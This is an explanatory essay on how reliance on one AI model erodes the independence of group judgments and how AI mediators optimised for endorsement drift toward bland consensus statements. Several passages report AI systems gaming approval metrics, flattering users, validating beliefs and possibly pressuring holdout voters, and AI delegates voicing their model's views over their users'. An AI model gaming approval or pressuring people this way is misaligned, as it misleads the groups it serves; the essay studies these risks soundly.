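One AI model can influence a whole group even without a mediator. If tenants each ask the same chatbot about heat pumps the night before a vote, many will arrive with the same answer and the same reasons, without having discussed the question with one another. A secret ballot can't reveal this, because nobody is hiding their opinion. This is common-source convergence, as with the five residents and their cost calculator, and an organiser who treats every vote as separate evidence will be much too confident in the result.

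### How many independent opinions a group has

Suppose *n* people estimate how much heat pumps would save each year, and the organiser averages their answers. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the average improves as more people join. Errors that come from the same source don't cancel. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is only as accurate as one taken from

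*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/*ρ*, and even a million people would count as 3.3. A correlation of just 0.05 reduces 100 people to about 17.

The correlation has to be between people's errors, not their opinions, because competent people often agree by responding to the same truth, which is no reason to discount them. Estimating *ρ* therefore requires questions with known answers. The formula also doesn't apply to differences in values, such as how much Edith should have to put up with to lower emissions.

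### What a common source does to a majority

The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when voters choose between two options, each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100 percent as the group grows.

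According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters who never influence one another can still violate the independence condition, because they may share evidence, concepts or even an overheated room. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Independent Opinions?* (2013) gives the example of a jury that sees more good in the defendant on sunny days. If one juror votes "innocent", another is then more likely to do so too, whatever the defendant did.

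Knowing all the common causes would make the votes independent again, but when the shared evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and a large group is almost certain to be wrong. So as the group grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the shared evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way). Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if most people blindly follow one opinion leader, the majority is no wiser than that leader.

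Some dependence between voters is harmless. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that very large groups still get the right answer if the average correlation between voters is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends this to other voting rules, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. That condition could well hold when neighbours influence each other, since most pairs of people in a country never affect each other. It fails when a fixed share of the population copies one chatbot, because that share doesn't shrink as the population grows.

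### A thousand voters and one model

Suppose a thousand tenants vote on whether heat pumps would cost less to run, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they judge independently, a majority will be right in all but about one in ten billion such votes.

Now suppose 600 of them copy an AI model that is right 80 percent of the time. Each copier becomes more accurate, and average individual accuracy rises to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72 percent. But 600 votes are a majority on their own, so the majority is right only when the model is. The group, which was almost never wrong before, is now wrong 20 percent of the time.

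Much less copying does nearly as much damage. When the model is wrong, all the correct votes have to come from people who didn't copy it. If those people are each right 60 percent of the time, the correct answer can be expected to win a majority only if they make up more than five sixths of the group.

| Share who copy the model | Average individual accuracy | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | Almost always |
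| 10% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 64% | 81% |
| 60% | 72% | 80% |

If only the 400 tenants who didn't copy the model voted, they would fail to produce a correct majority about 3 times in 100,000. An organiser who knew which tenants had copied could count the other votes separately and get a far more reliable answer than the whole group gives. This assumes that the 400 don't share some other source, such as a newspaper.

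In a small group, the model's opinion should still count, but only once. If Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev all copied a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and Edith, who is right 70 percent of the time, reached the same answer on her own, the odds that the answer is right are 4 × 7/3, or about 9 to 1. That is a probability of about 90 percent.

### Does AI use make people's views more alike?

Real users vary in how much they rely on a model. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all, and their essays were as varied as those of people without access. The heavy users' essays clustered tightly in a plot of text embeddings and were 68.9 percent more likely than the control group's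 to take a neutral position. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

However, heavy users chose to rely on the chatbot. People with no firm view on money and happiness may be the most likely to let a chatbot write the essay, and they would have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem.

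The same researchers also ran a test whose results self-selection can't explain. In 2021, students had written 86 essays about self-driving cars and revised them after expert feedback. The researchers had three AI models revise the same first drafts using the same feedback. The students had made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger ones, mostly in a common direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". After a model's grammar edit, the essay said instead that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

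If many members of the public have a chatbot draft or tidy their written comments, the comments may look more moderate and more alike than the views of the people who sent them.

Similar wording doesn't always mean similar ideas, though. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied code that people submitted to data science contests between 2019 and 2026. The code became more alike on the surface, but the approaches to the problems did not. This result may not carry over to policy opinions, because contestants have a reason to look for approaches that others have missed, and tenants answering a consultation don't. It is still a good reason to compare people's arguments as well as their phrasing.

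A study of creative writing suggests the same trade-off as the case of the thousand voters. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser's finding that access to AI ideas made individual stories more creative, according to raters, but made the stories more similar to one another.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Tenants who use different chatbots may still make the same mistakes, so their errors may not cancel out. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even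 when they had different developers and designs. More accurate models may therefore be less useful as checks on one another.

Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random picking would predict because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, which accounts for how often each of the two models is wrong and how strongly other models' wrong answers cluster on the same question. This baseline helps identify pairs of models that are unusually alike, but it can't show whether models in general are more alike than people, because it already includes any mistakes that all models tend to make.

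*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how agreement among models can mislead. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time.

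In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, on forecasting 568 events from the prediction site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three such models count as 1.2 independent opinions, and three people as roughly 1.9 to 2.5.

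That comparison probably makes the models look too similar. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so an unforeseeable outcome adds to every model's error. Two strangers who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors. The combined forecasts of the site's users had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. If all of the users' error came from unforeseeable events, then after removing that part from the models' errors, what remained would still have a correlation of roughly 0.5, and the three models would count as 1.5 independent opinions.

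*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) also finds that models resemble one another more than they resemble people. But unlike the readers, the models had instructions, which could account for some of the difference.

Letting models confer can reduce their independence further. When Bito and colleagues told six models that their peers had extra information about a choice, five sided with the peers more often. *More Is Not More* (2026) reports that AI personas converged on shared ways of framing an issue when they discussed it, without being asked to reach a consensus. An organiser who wants several models' opinions should ask each one separately.

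### When several AI advisers agree

People tend to find agreement among AI systems convincing. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 crowdworkers to make 50 predictions each about whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. For each one, participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

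The table shows what happened with three advisers when participants had first disagreed with the majority of the panel.

| Task | Panel | Switched to the panel's answer | Kept a correct answer when the panel was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 84% | 21% |
| | Split 2 to 1 | 44% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 56% | 42% |
| | Split 2 to 1 | 28% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 63% | 32% |
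| | Split 2 to 1 | 35% | 65% |

With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced switching from 67 to 38 percent on the reoffending task and from 65 to 42 percent on the dating task, much as one ally helped subjects in the line experiment. One participant's explanation, that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", describes informational conformity towards machines.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible. If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are fully independent, a unanimous answer has a 93 percent chance of being right. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is 70 percent. Participants could not know where in that range their panel fell, but it was unlikely to be at the top because the advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases.

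The researchers didn't control when the advisers agreed. The advisers probably agreed more often on clear-cut cases, where a careless first guess would also have been easier to correct. Some of the extra switching may therefore be a response to the case itself. A study could rule this out by randomly showing participants on the same case either only the advisers who agreed or a panel that included a dissenter.

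### When influence makes a group more accurate

The worry about lost independence predates chatbots. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their answers over several rounds. Some saw the average of other people's answers, some saw every individual answer, and a control group saw neither. People who saw others' answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not improve.

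Later experiments complicate this result. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found that group estimates became more accurate when everyone had similar influence, even though individual estimates grew more alike. When a few central people dominated, group estimates tended to get worse.

A chatbot that everyone consults is as central as an influence can be, but it is not necessarily harmful, because the effect of concentrated influence depends on people's first guesses. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found this dependence in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, which reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. If most guesses are reasonable but a few are wildly high, concentrated influence tends to help.

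Suppose heat pumps would save £300 a year, and the five residents guess £200, £250, £300, £350 and £4,000. Their average is £1,020. If everyone moves halfway towards the person who guessed £250, the average falls to £635, which is still bad but much closer. If the last guess had been £400 instead, the average would have started at exactly £300, and the same influence would have lowered it to £275. A shared model should therefore be most useful on questions where some people's unaided guesses are far off, provided its own answer is reasonable. (Taking the median of the first guesses, £300, would have dealt with the wild guess without any influence at all.)

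### Why a shared source can be a good thing

Convergence on a shared source isn't a fault in itself, because evidence has to spread somehow. If the engineer's report on the flue is right, the organiser should want everyone to read it and believe it. The briefing in a deliberative poll is also a shared source. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes ideal deliberation as a process in which each person comes to draw on every source that anyone brought. Good deliberation can therefore make people's remaining errors more correlated, but it is still worthwhile if they make fewer errors.

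Tenants should not avoid a good adviser just to keep their votes independent. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time does better by following a model that is right 80 percent of the time, and if the model were right 99.9 percent of the time, the group would lose almost nothing by copying it. The organiser should discount the number of people who agree, but not the model's answer.

The main question is whether the model is more reliable than the pooled judgment of people who haven't consulted it. On the Metaculus questions, the users' combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models. But Metaculus users are unusually good forecasters, and today's models are stronger than those three, so an organiser can't assume that either the model or the pooled judgment would be more accurate on a local question about heating.

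Chatbot answers are also harder to check than a briefing. Advocates on both sides can review a briefing before the event, and everyone can see what it says. Chatbot answers are private and depend on how each person words the question, so a mistake that 300 tenants share may never be noticed.

### How to test for a shared source

The simplest precaution is to collect everyone's opinion in private before they consult anything. The organiser can use these first answers as a more independent vote and to see who later changed their answers. But Deutsch and Gerard found that writing down an answer first also makes people harder to sway, so this precaution may weaken the influence of good advice as well as bad.

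The organiser should then ask each person which sources they used, including the name of any AI model, what they asked it and what it answered. If supporters of heat pumps mostly name the same chatbot and give the same two reasons, their agreement may come from it. But the organiser can't tell from a log alone whether the chatbot changed their minds, because people who already liked heat pumps may have been more likely to ask about them.

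Random assignment can settle that. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers who have no AI, one general assistant or two specialised assistants, and measures how varied their ideas are across the group. The housing association could use a similar design and ask tenants to estimate the yearly saving for a comparable block where it already knows the saving is £300. The results below are invented.

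| What tenants consult | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £330 | £200 |
| The same AI model | £450 | £60 |
| One of four AI models, chosen at random | £440 | £80 |
| A fact sheet checked by both sides | £305 | £60 |

Tenants who used the same model agreed as closely as tenants who read the fact sheet, so only the averages show which convergence was healthy. The fact-sheet group's average was near the true figure, while the single-model group's was £150 too high. Using four models made the estimates slightly more varied but hardly reduced the average error, which suggests that the models share a mistake. The association needed the group that consulted nothing to tell whether tenants already made that mistake without a model.

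Spiro used a regression to separate movement towards the truth from movement towards a model. Adapted to the tenants, it is

change in answer = constant + *a* × (truth − first answer) + *b* × (model's answer − first answer)

If Edith's first answer is £100, the truth is £300 and the model's answer is £500, she starts £200 below the truth and £400 below the model. A positive *b* means that people moved towards the model's answer by more than the truth can explain. When the model is right, the two gaps are identical, so the organiser has to include questions that the model gets wrong.

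The regression gave a *b* of 0.023 (standard error 0.025) for 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Spiro found no sign that AI had influenced the forecasters, but estimates that the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The second forecasts also dated from early 2023, when few people had used chatbots for long, and the comparison used answers from later models, which those forecasters could not have consulted.

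For ordinary survey answers, this method also needs a control group, because regression to the mean alone can make *b* positive. The association should run the same analysis on tenants who consulted nothing and subtract their *b* from the *b* of tenants who used the model.

When the association reports the result, it should publish the final vote alongside the vote taken before anyone consulted a source, and include the share of supporters who relied on the same model. The landlord learns much more from "Support rose from 52 to 71 percent, and 60 percent of supporters had asked the same chatbot" than from "71 percent of tenants agree".

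## What happens when consensus becomes the target

When a mediator writes down what a group seems to share, high endorsement is a fair sign that the text is right. Endorsement becomes a less reliable sign once the mediator writes many drafts and keeps the one people rate highest.

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the same problem in monetary policy in the 1970s. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how statistical regularities tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalised the point into what is now called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

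### How a platitude wins

Suppose the five residents can repair the old boiler, buy a new gas one, install a hybrid system or install heat pumps. The mediator writes three drafts, and each resident rates their agreement with each draft from 1 to 7.

| Draft | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Edith | Mean | Options ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our heating should be warm, safe and affordable | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6.8 | 0 of 4 |
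| Replace the old boiler before winter, because its flue fails a safety rule | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.4 | 1 of 4 |
| Install heat pumps next year | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 3 of 4 |

The "warm, safe and affordable" draft has the highest mean and the highest minimum. It also wins under the Schulze method, because it beats the second draft 5 to 0 and the third 4 to 1. Even the proportional veto that Chooi and colleagues studied wouldn't block it, since only Ana prefers another draft. But it rules out none of the four options, so the landlord learns nothing from it. The residents also agreed that the old boiler has to go, which was useful, but the selection process discarded that point.

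A draft's rating reflects both how much common ground it captures and how easy it is to agree with for other reasons. If the two vary independently and equally across drafts, and both are normally distributed, the best-rated of 16 drafts will score about 1.8 standard deviations above average. Half of that lead will come from common ground, so the group is still better off than with a random draft. The harm starts when deleting content gains more approval than it loses, because each deletion then raises the rating until no content is left.

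*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes results in which the effect of selecting harder depends on the extreme cases. If drafts that win far more agreement than their quality warrants are more common than exceptionally good ones, selecting harder for agreement stops helping and can eventually do damage. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this kind of damage in language models. As they optimised harder against a learned model of human approval, the score from that model kept rising, while a second score that stood in for people's real judgment peaked and then fell.

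Besides being vague, a draft can raise endorsement by flattering its readers ("As neighbours who listen to one another, we...") or by leaving out the question that divides them, such as who pays. If the target is the rating after several rounds, a mediator can also raise it by pressuring the raters instead of changing the text, for example by reminding a dissenter each round that she is the only one blocking agreement.

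### Where the pressure enters the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine picks each statement from 16 drafts by predicting how members would vote and simulating an election. When Tessler, Evans and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that this election contributed most to high endorsement. So the step that makes the statements popular is also the one most exposed to Goodhart's law. The exposure grows with the number of drafts, and the researchers mention 32 as a possible number.

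Some features of the system work against this tendency. The drafting model was trained on quality ratings instead of agreement ratings, which should discourage platitudes. Participants can also complain in their critiques that a draft avoids the issue. Outside raters found the system's statements more informative than those of human mediators, so selection had not stripped out their content in groups of five. A more direct test would compare the winning drafts with the 15 that lost.

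### How vague are consensus statements in practice?

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguous statements win broader support. They ask varied raters whether a statement permits or prohibits each of several concrete cases. If a share *x* of the verdicts on a case is "permitted", the case scores

4*x*(1 − *x*)

which is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict and 1 when the verdicts split evenly. The statement's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases. If three of the five residents think "warm, safe and affordable" permits a new gas boiler and two think it doesn't, that case scores 0.96.

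AI models rated the ambiguity of Habermas Machine statements on eight topics and of comments from four online consultations, one in Taiwan and three in Austria. In the consultations, ambiguous comments did not attract more support across opposing groups. In the Habermas Machine data, "strongly agree" became much less common as ambiguity rose, while neutral answers and slight agreement became more common. Disagreement hardly changed, so ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over opponents.

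This is the best evidence against the fear of platitudes, but it isn't conclusive. A statement can be empty without being ambiguous. If every rater says that "warm, safe and affordable" permits all four options, the phrase scores 0, the same as a precise regulation. The AI raters' scores also correlated at only 0.48 with human scores on a test set of 20 university speech policies, and Dong and colleagues did not compare them with human scores on the deliberation data. Most of the Habermas Machine statements had presumably already won a simulated election, so the data can't show whether the election favoured vague drafts.

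People write more vaguely when they are rewarded for winning approval. In *Agora* (2026), Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers, and offered a $50 bonus for the proposals with the most support. An AI model predicted that support from interviews with 90 people. Some students could hear the interviewees explain their views, while others saw only how predicted support was distributed. Both groups raised predicted support from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent, but the students who saw only the numbers acknowledged other perspectives less in their statements (0.31 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). One of them described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning".

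The two groups' statements did not differ significantly in specificity (1.57 and 1.68 out of 3). But both groups had the same bonus, so the experiment can't show how specific the statements would have been without it.

The most direct measurements come from Habermolt, a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) used ten methods to produce consensus statements for ten of its deliberations. Two AI judges compared each statement with a baseline a model had written in one step, and decided which represented each participant better. They also rated how actionable the statements were, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (something like drafted law).

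| Method | Judge | Preferred to baseline | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT | 50% | 1.8 |
| | Claude | 50% | 1.4 |
| One step, with an instruction to be specific | GPT | 26% | 3.9 |
| | Claude | 87% | 2.9 |
| Habermolt's vote among the agents' own drafts | GPT | 62% | 2.2 |
| | Claude | 93% | 1.5 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing everyone and being actionable. The GPT judge's ratings support this, but the Claude judge rated the specific statements almost as representative as the voted ones and nearly twice as actionable. Being specific may therefore make a statement only slightly less representative. The vote didn't make statements vaguer than the baseline, perhaps because Habermolt instructs its agents to rank vague statements low. Even so, the winning statements typically gave a general direction without specifying who should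 do what.

Individual examples of bland consensus statements are easy to find. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a group that was asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy. One member thought the golden age was long gone, and another thought we were living in it now. A prompting-based version of the Habermas Machine produced a statement describing the concept as "complex and contentious".

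There is less evidence for the other dangers. Chatbots are known to flatter individual users, but it is not known whether mediators learn to flatter groups. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites experiments in which chatbots that validated people's beliefs made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet people saw these chatbots as unbiased. There is also little evidence about pressure on holdouts, because the Habermas Machine doesn't lobby individuals. An AI facilitator that messages members privately could lobby them, and a facilitator of this kind in the hiring trial made unanimous votes much more likely.

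### Endorsing a record of disagreement

The designers defend endorsement by arguing that people may approve a statement as a fair record of "settled disagreement". Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that common ground can consist of propositions people accept for the sake of the conversation, without deeply believing them. Such common ground might be "the group agrees on X but disagrees on Y", so later negotiators would know where to concentrate. They intend the statements as proposals for people to amend or reject, not as binding policy.

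Tessler and colleagues also point out that people cannot act together without some agreement. The residents share one boiler, so even doing nothing is a collective choice.

Both points are sound, but neither makes endorsement a safe target. A careful record of the residents' dispute and the "warm, safe and affordable" draft could both get an average endorsement rating of 6.8, but only the record would help the landlord. The need for collective action is a reason to want agreement that is specific enough to act on.

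### Rewarding support from every group

Polis, the platform behind the four consultations, lets participants submit short comments and vote on one another's. Software sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis then scores comments for support across the groups:

score = (*A*₁ + 1)/(*V*₁ + 2) × (*A*₂ + 1)/(*V*₂ + 2) × ...

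For each group, *A* is the number of people who agreed and *V* is the number who voted. Adding 1 to *A* and 2 to *V* makes the estimate one half for a group that hasn't voted yet. In this example, 98 tenants belong to a group that mostly likes heat pumps and 38 to a group that mostly doesn't.

| Comment | Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
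| Install heat pumps next year | 97 of 98 | 11 of 38 | 79% | 0.98 × 0.30 = 0.29 |
| Get independent costings for every option first | 74 of 98 | 29 of 38 | 76% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 |

The heat pump comment has more support overall, but the costings comment scores almost twice as high.

Because the score is a product, a small united group can give any comment a low score by voting against it, and might do so insincerely to gain bargaining power. The score also depends on how the software divides voters into groups. If it split the 38 tenants into two groups with the same views, the heat pump comment's score would fall to about 0.09 without anyone changing a vote. A comment can also score higher if its opponents never see it. The heat pump comment would score 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 if the smaller group hadn't voted on it, so an organiser should require a minimum number of votes from each group.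 A comment such as "warm, safe and affordable" would probably score higher than either comment.

Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, uses a more elaborate score. Contributors rate one another's notes as helpful or not. In March 2022 the system replaced majority rule with a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) describe in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. At its core is the model

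rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates a note's helpfulness and slant from everyone's past ratings. According to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose the baseline and generosity add up to 0.2 for every rater, and two camps have viewpoints of 0.8 and −0.8. If the first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the model fits these ratings exactly with a helpfulness of 0.3 and a slant of 0.625. The note fails because its helpfulness is too low and its slant is too high, even if the camp that likes it is four times as large. A note with an average rating of 0.8 from each camp has a helpfulness of 0.6 and no slant, so it passes.

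Bridging therefore resists a flood of fake votes from one side, but *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that coordinated accounts can still manipulate the core algorithm, so X adds other protections. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging also does nothing about omissions. It also cites evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some domains. That is encouraging for factual notes, but a group statement often contains no checkable claim.

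### Rewarding a good map of the dispute

A mediator could instead aim to describe the disagreement accurately. Polis already does part of this by letting participants read the comments most typical of each group alongside the points of common ground, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* explains.

The organiser can score such a map by asking outsiders to use it to predict how each resident would vote on the four options. A platitude would score badly because it wouldn't help them predict anyone's vote. But a mediator with this target would gain by exaggerating differences, because two neat camps are easier to predict than five people with mixed feelings. Residents who read that they belong to a camp might also start to act like it. To check for exaggeration, the organiser can ask each resident whether the map overstates how far apart the residents are. Even if the map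 is accurate, the landlord still has to choose the boiler.

### Rewarding the quality of deliberation

Enríquez and colleagues want developers to evaluate AI systems on deliberative quality instead of engagement or user satisfaction, since users may prefer validation to challenge. Possible measures include how well people justify their views, the Deliberative Reason Index, knowledge gain and the diversity of perspectives. They also distinguish AI that finds agreement among statements people have written from AI that generates the consensus itself. They think the second kind risks replacing human deliberation.

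A platitude would do little to raise scores on most of these measures, but each can be gamed in its own way. Conformity can raise the Deliberative Reason Index, and a mediator could raise knowledge gain by teaching the answers to the quiz. The proposed benchmarks also include consensus formation, so a developer who optimised for the whole set would still benefit from manufacturing agreement. Ravi and colleagues make the more modest proposal that their own tool show users a rating of the statement's quality next to its predicted support.

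### When AI delegates agree

On Habermolt, agents can reach agreement before any of the people they represent have considered the evidence. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their values, and then joins deliberations on a schedule. It writes an opinion for the user, can propose consensus statements, and ranks the candidate statements. If the five residents each had an agent, the agents could unanimously support a statement on heating before any resident had heard about the flue.

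Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through a platform-hosted agent ever revised one. The agents may also be expressing their model's views more than their users'. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to give one may hold more distinctive views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated deliberation changes the views of the people it represents.

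Agreement among agents can also be a poor guide to what people would have agreed on. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. Among the 45 groups in which every person had spoken, 51 percent of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85 percent of the agent groups in a model's chat mode and 96 percent in its reasoning mode. When Shao disguised the puzzle so that the model couldn't rely on remembering the answer, 74 percent of the agent groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer.

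On the original puzzle, reasoning agents reached full agreement in 91 percent of groups even when they couldn't see one another's messages, so most of that agreement came from a common source rather than from discussion. But Shao found too little agreement on a subjective task, so whether agents agree too much or too little may depend on the question.

### Safeguards

The most useful protection is a measure that plays no part in choosing the statement. For example, outsiders could read each published text and mark which of the four options it rules out. The housing association could then vary how many drafts the mediator chooses from and find the point where selection starts to do harm. These results are invented.

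| Drafts to choose from | Average endorsement | Options ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 6.1 | 0.4 |

Endorsement keeps rising after the fourth draft, but the mediator is by then gaining approval by removing content. The association should stop there and use a different check next time. If it keeps adjusting the mediator's prompts to improve this count, the drafts will eventually score higher on it without being better, as already happened with endorsement.

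Requiring a minimum level of specificity can screen out platitudes before anyone votes. On the scale Ravi and colleagues used, a statement gets 0 for no clear stance, 1 for a general direction, 2 for one specified detail and 3 for several connected details. If the association required at least a 2, "warm, safe and affordable" would be excluded and the draft about replacing the boiler before winter would win. A minimum length protects less well, since the students in the experiment added words to hide their meaning. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* combines a minimum length with an instruction to be very detailed.

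People, rather than AI models, should judge whether a statement meets the standard. Dong and colleagues wrote policies whose wording disguised how ambiguous they were, and AI models that simply rated each text ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The association also shouldn't aim for the most specific statement possible. Dong and colleagues note that some ambiguity lets a rule adapt to unforeseen circumstances, and a mediator rewarded for detail could invent a deadline that no resident had suggested.

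"No agreement" has to be an acceptable result. The association could decide in advance to publish a description of the dispute if no draft meets the specificity standard and gets at least a 4 from every resident. It should pay the mediator the same either way and limit the number of revisions, so that nobody gains by wearing Edith down.

Finally, the association should report what people agree on, what they learned and who still disagrees. For the five residents, the report might read: "All five accept that the old boiler must go before winter. Three favour heat pumps and two oppose them. Four knew about the flue by the end, compared with one at the start. Edith's dissent is attached." The landlord can then order the old boiler's removal and see that the choice of a replacement is still open.
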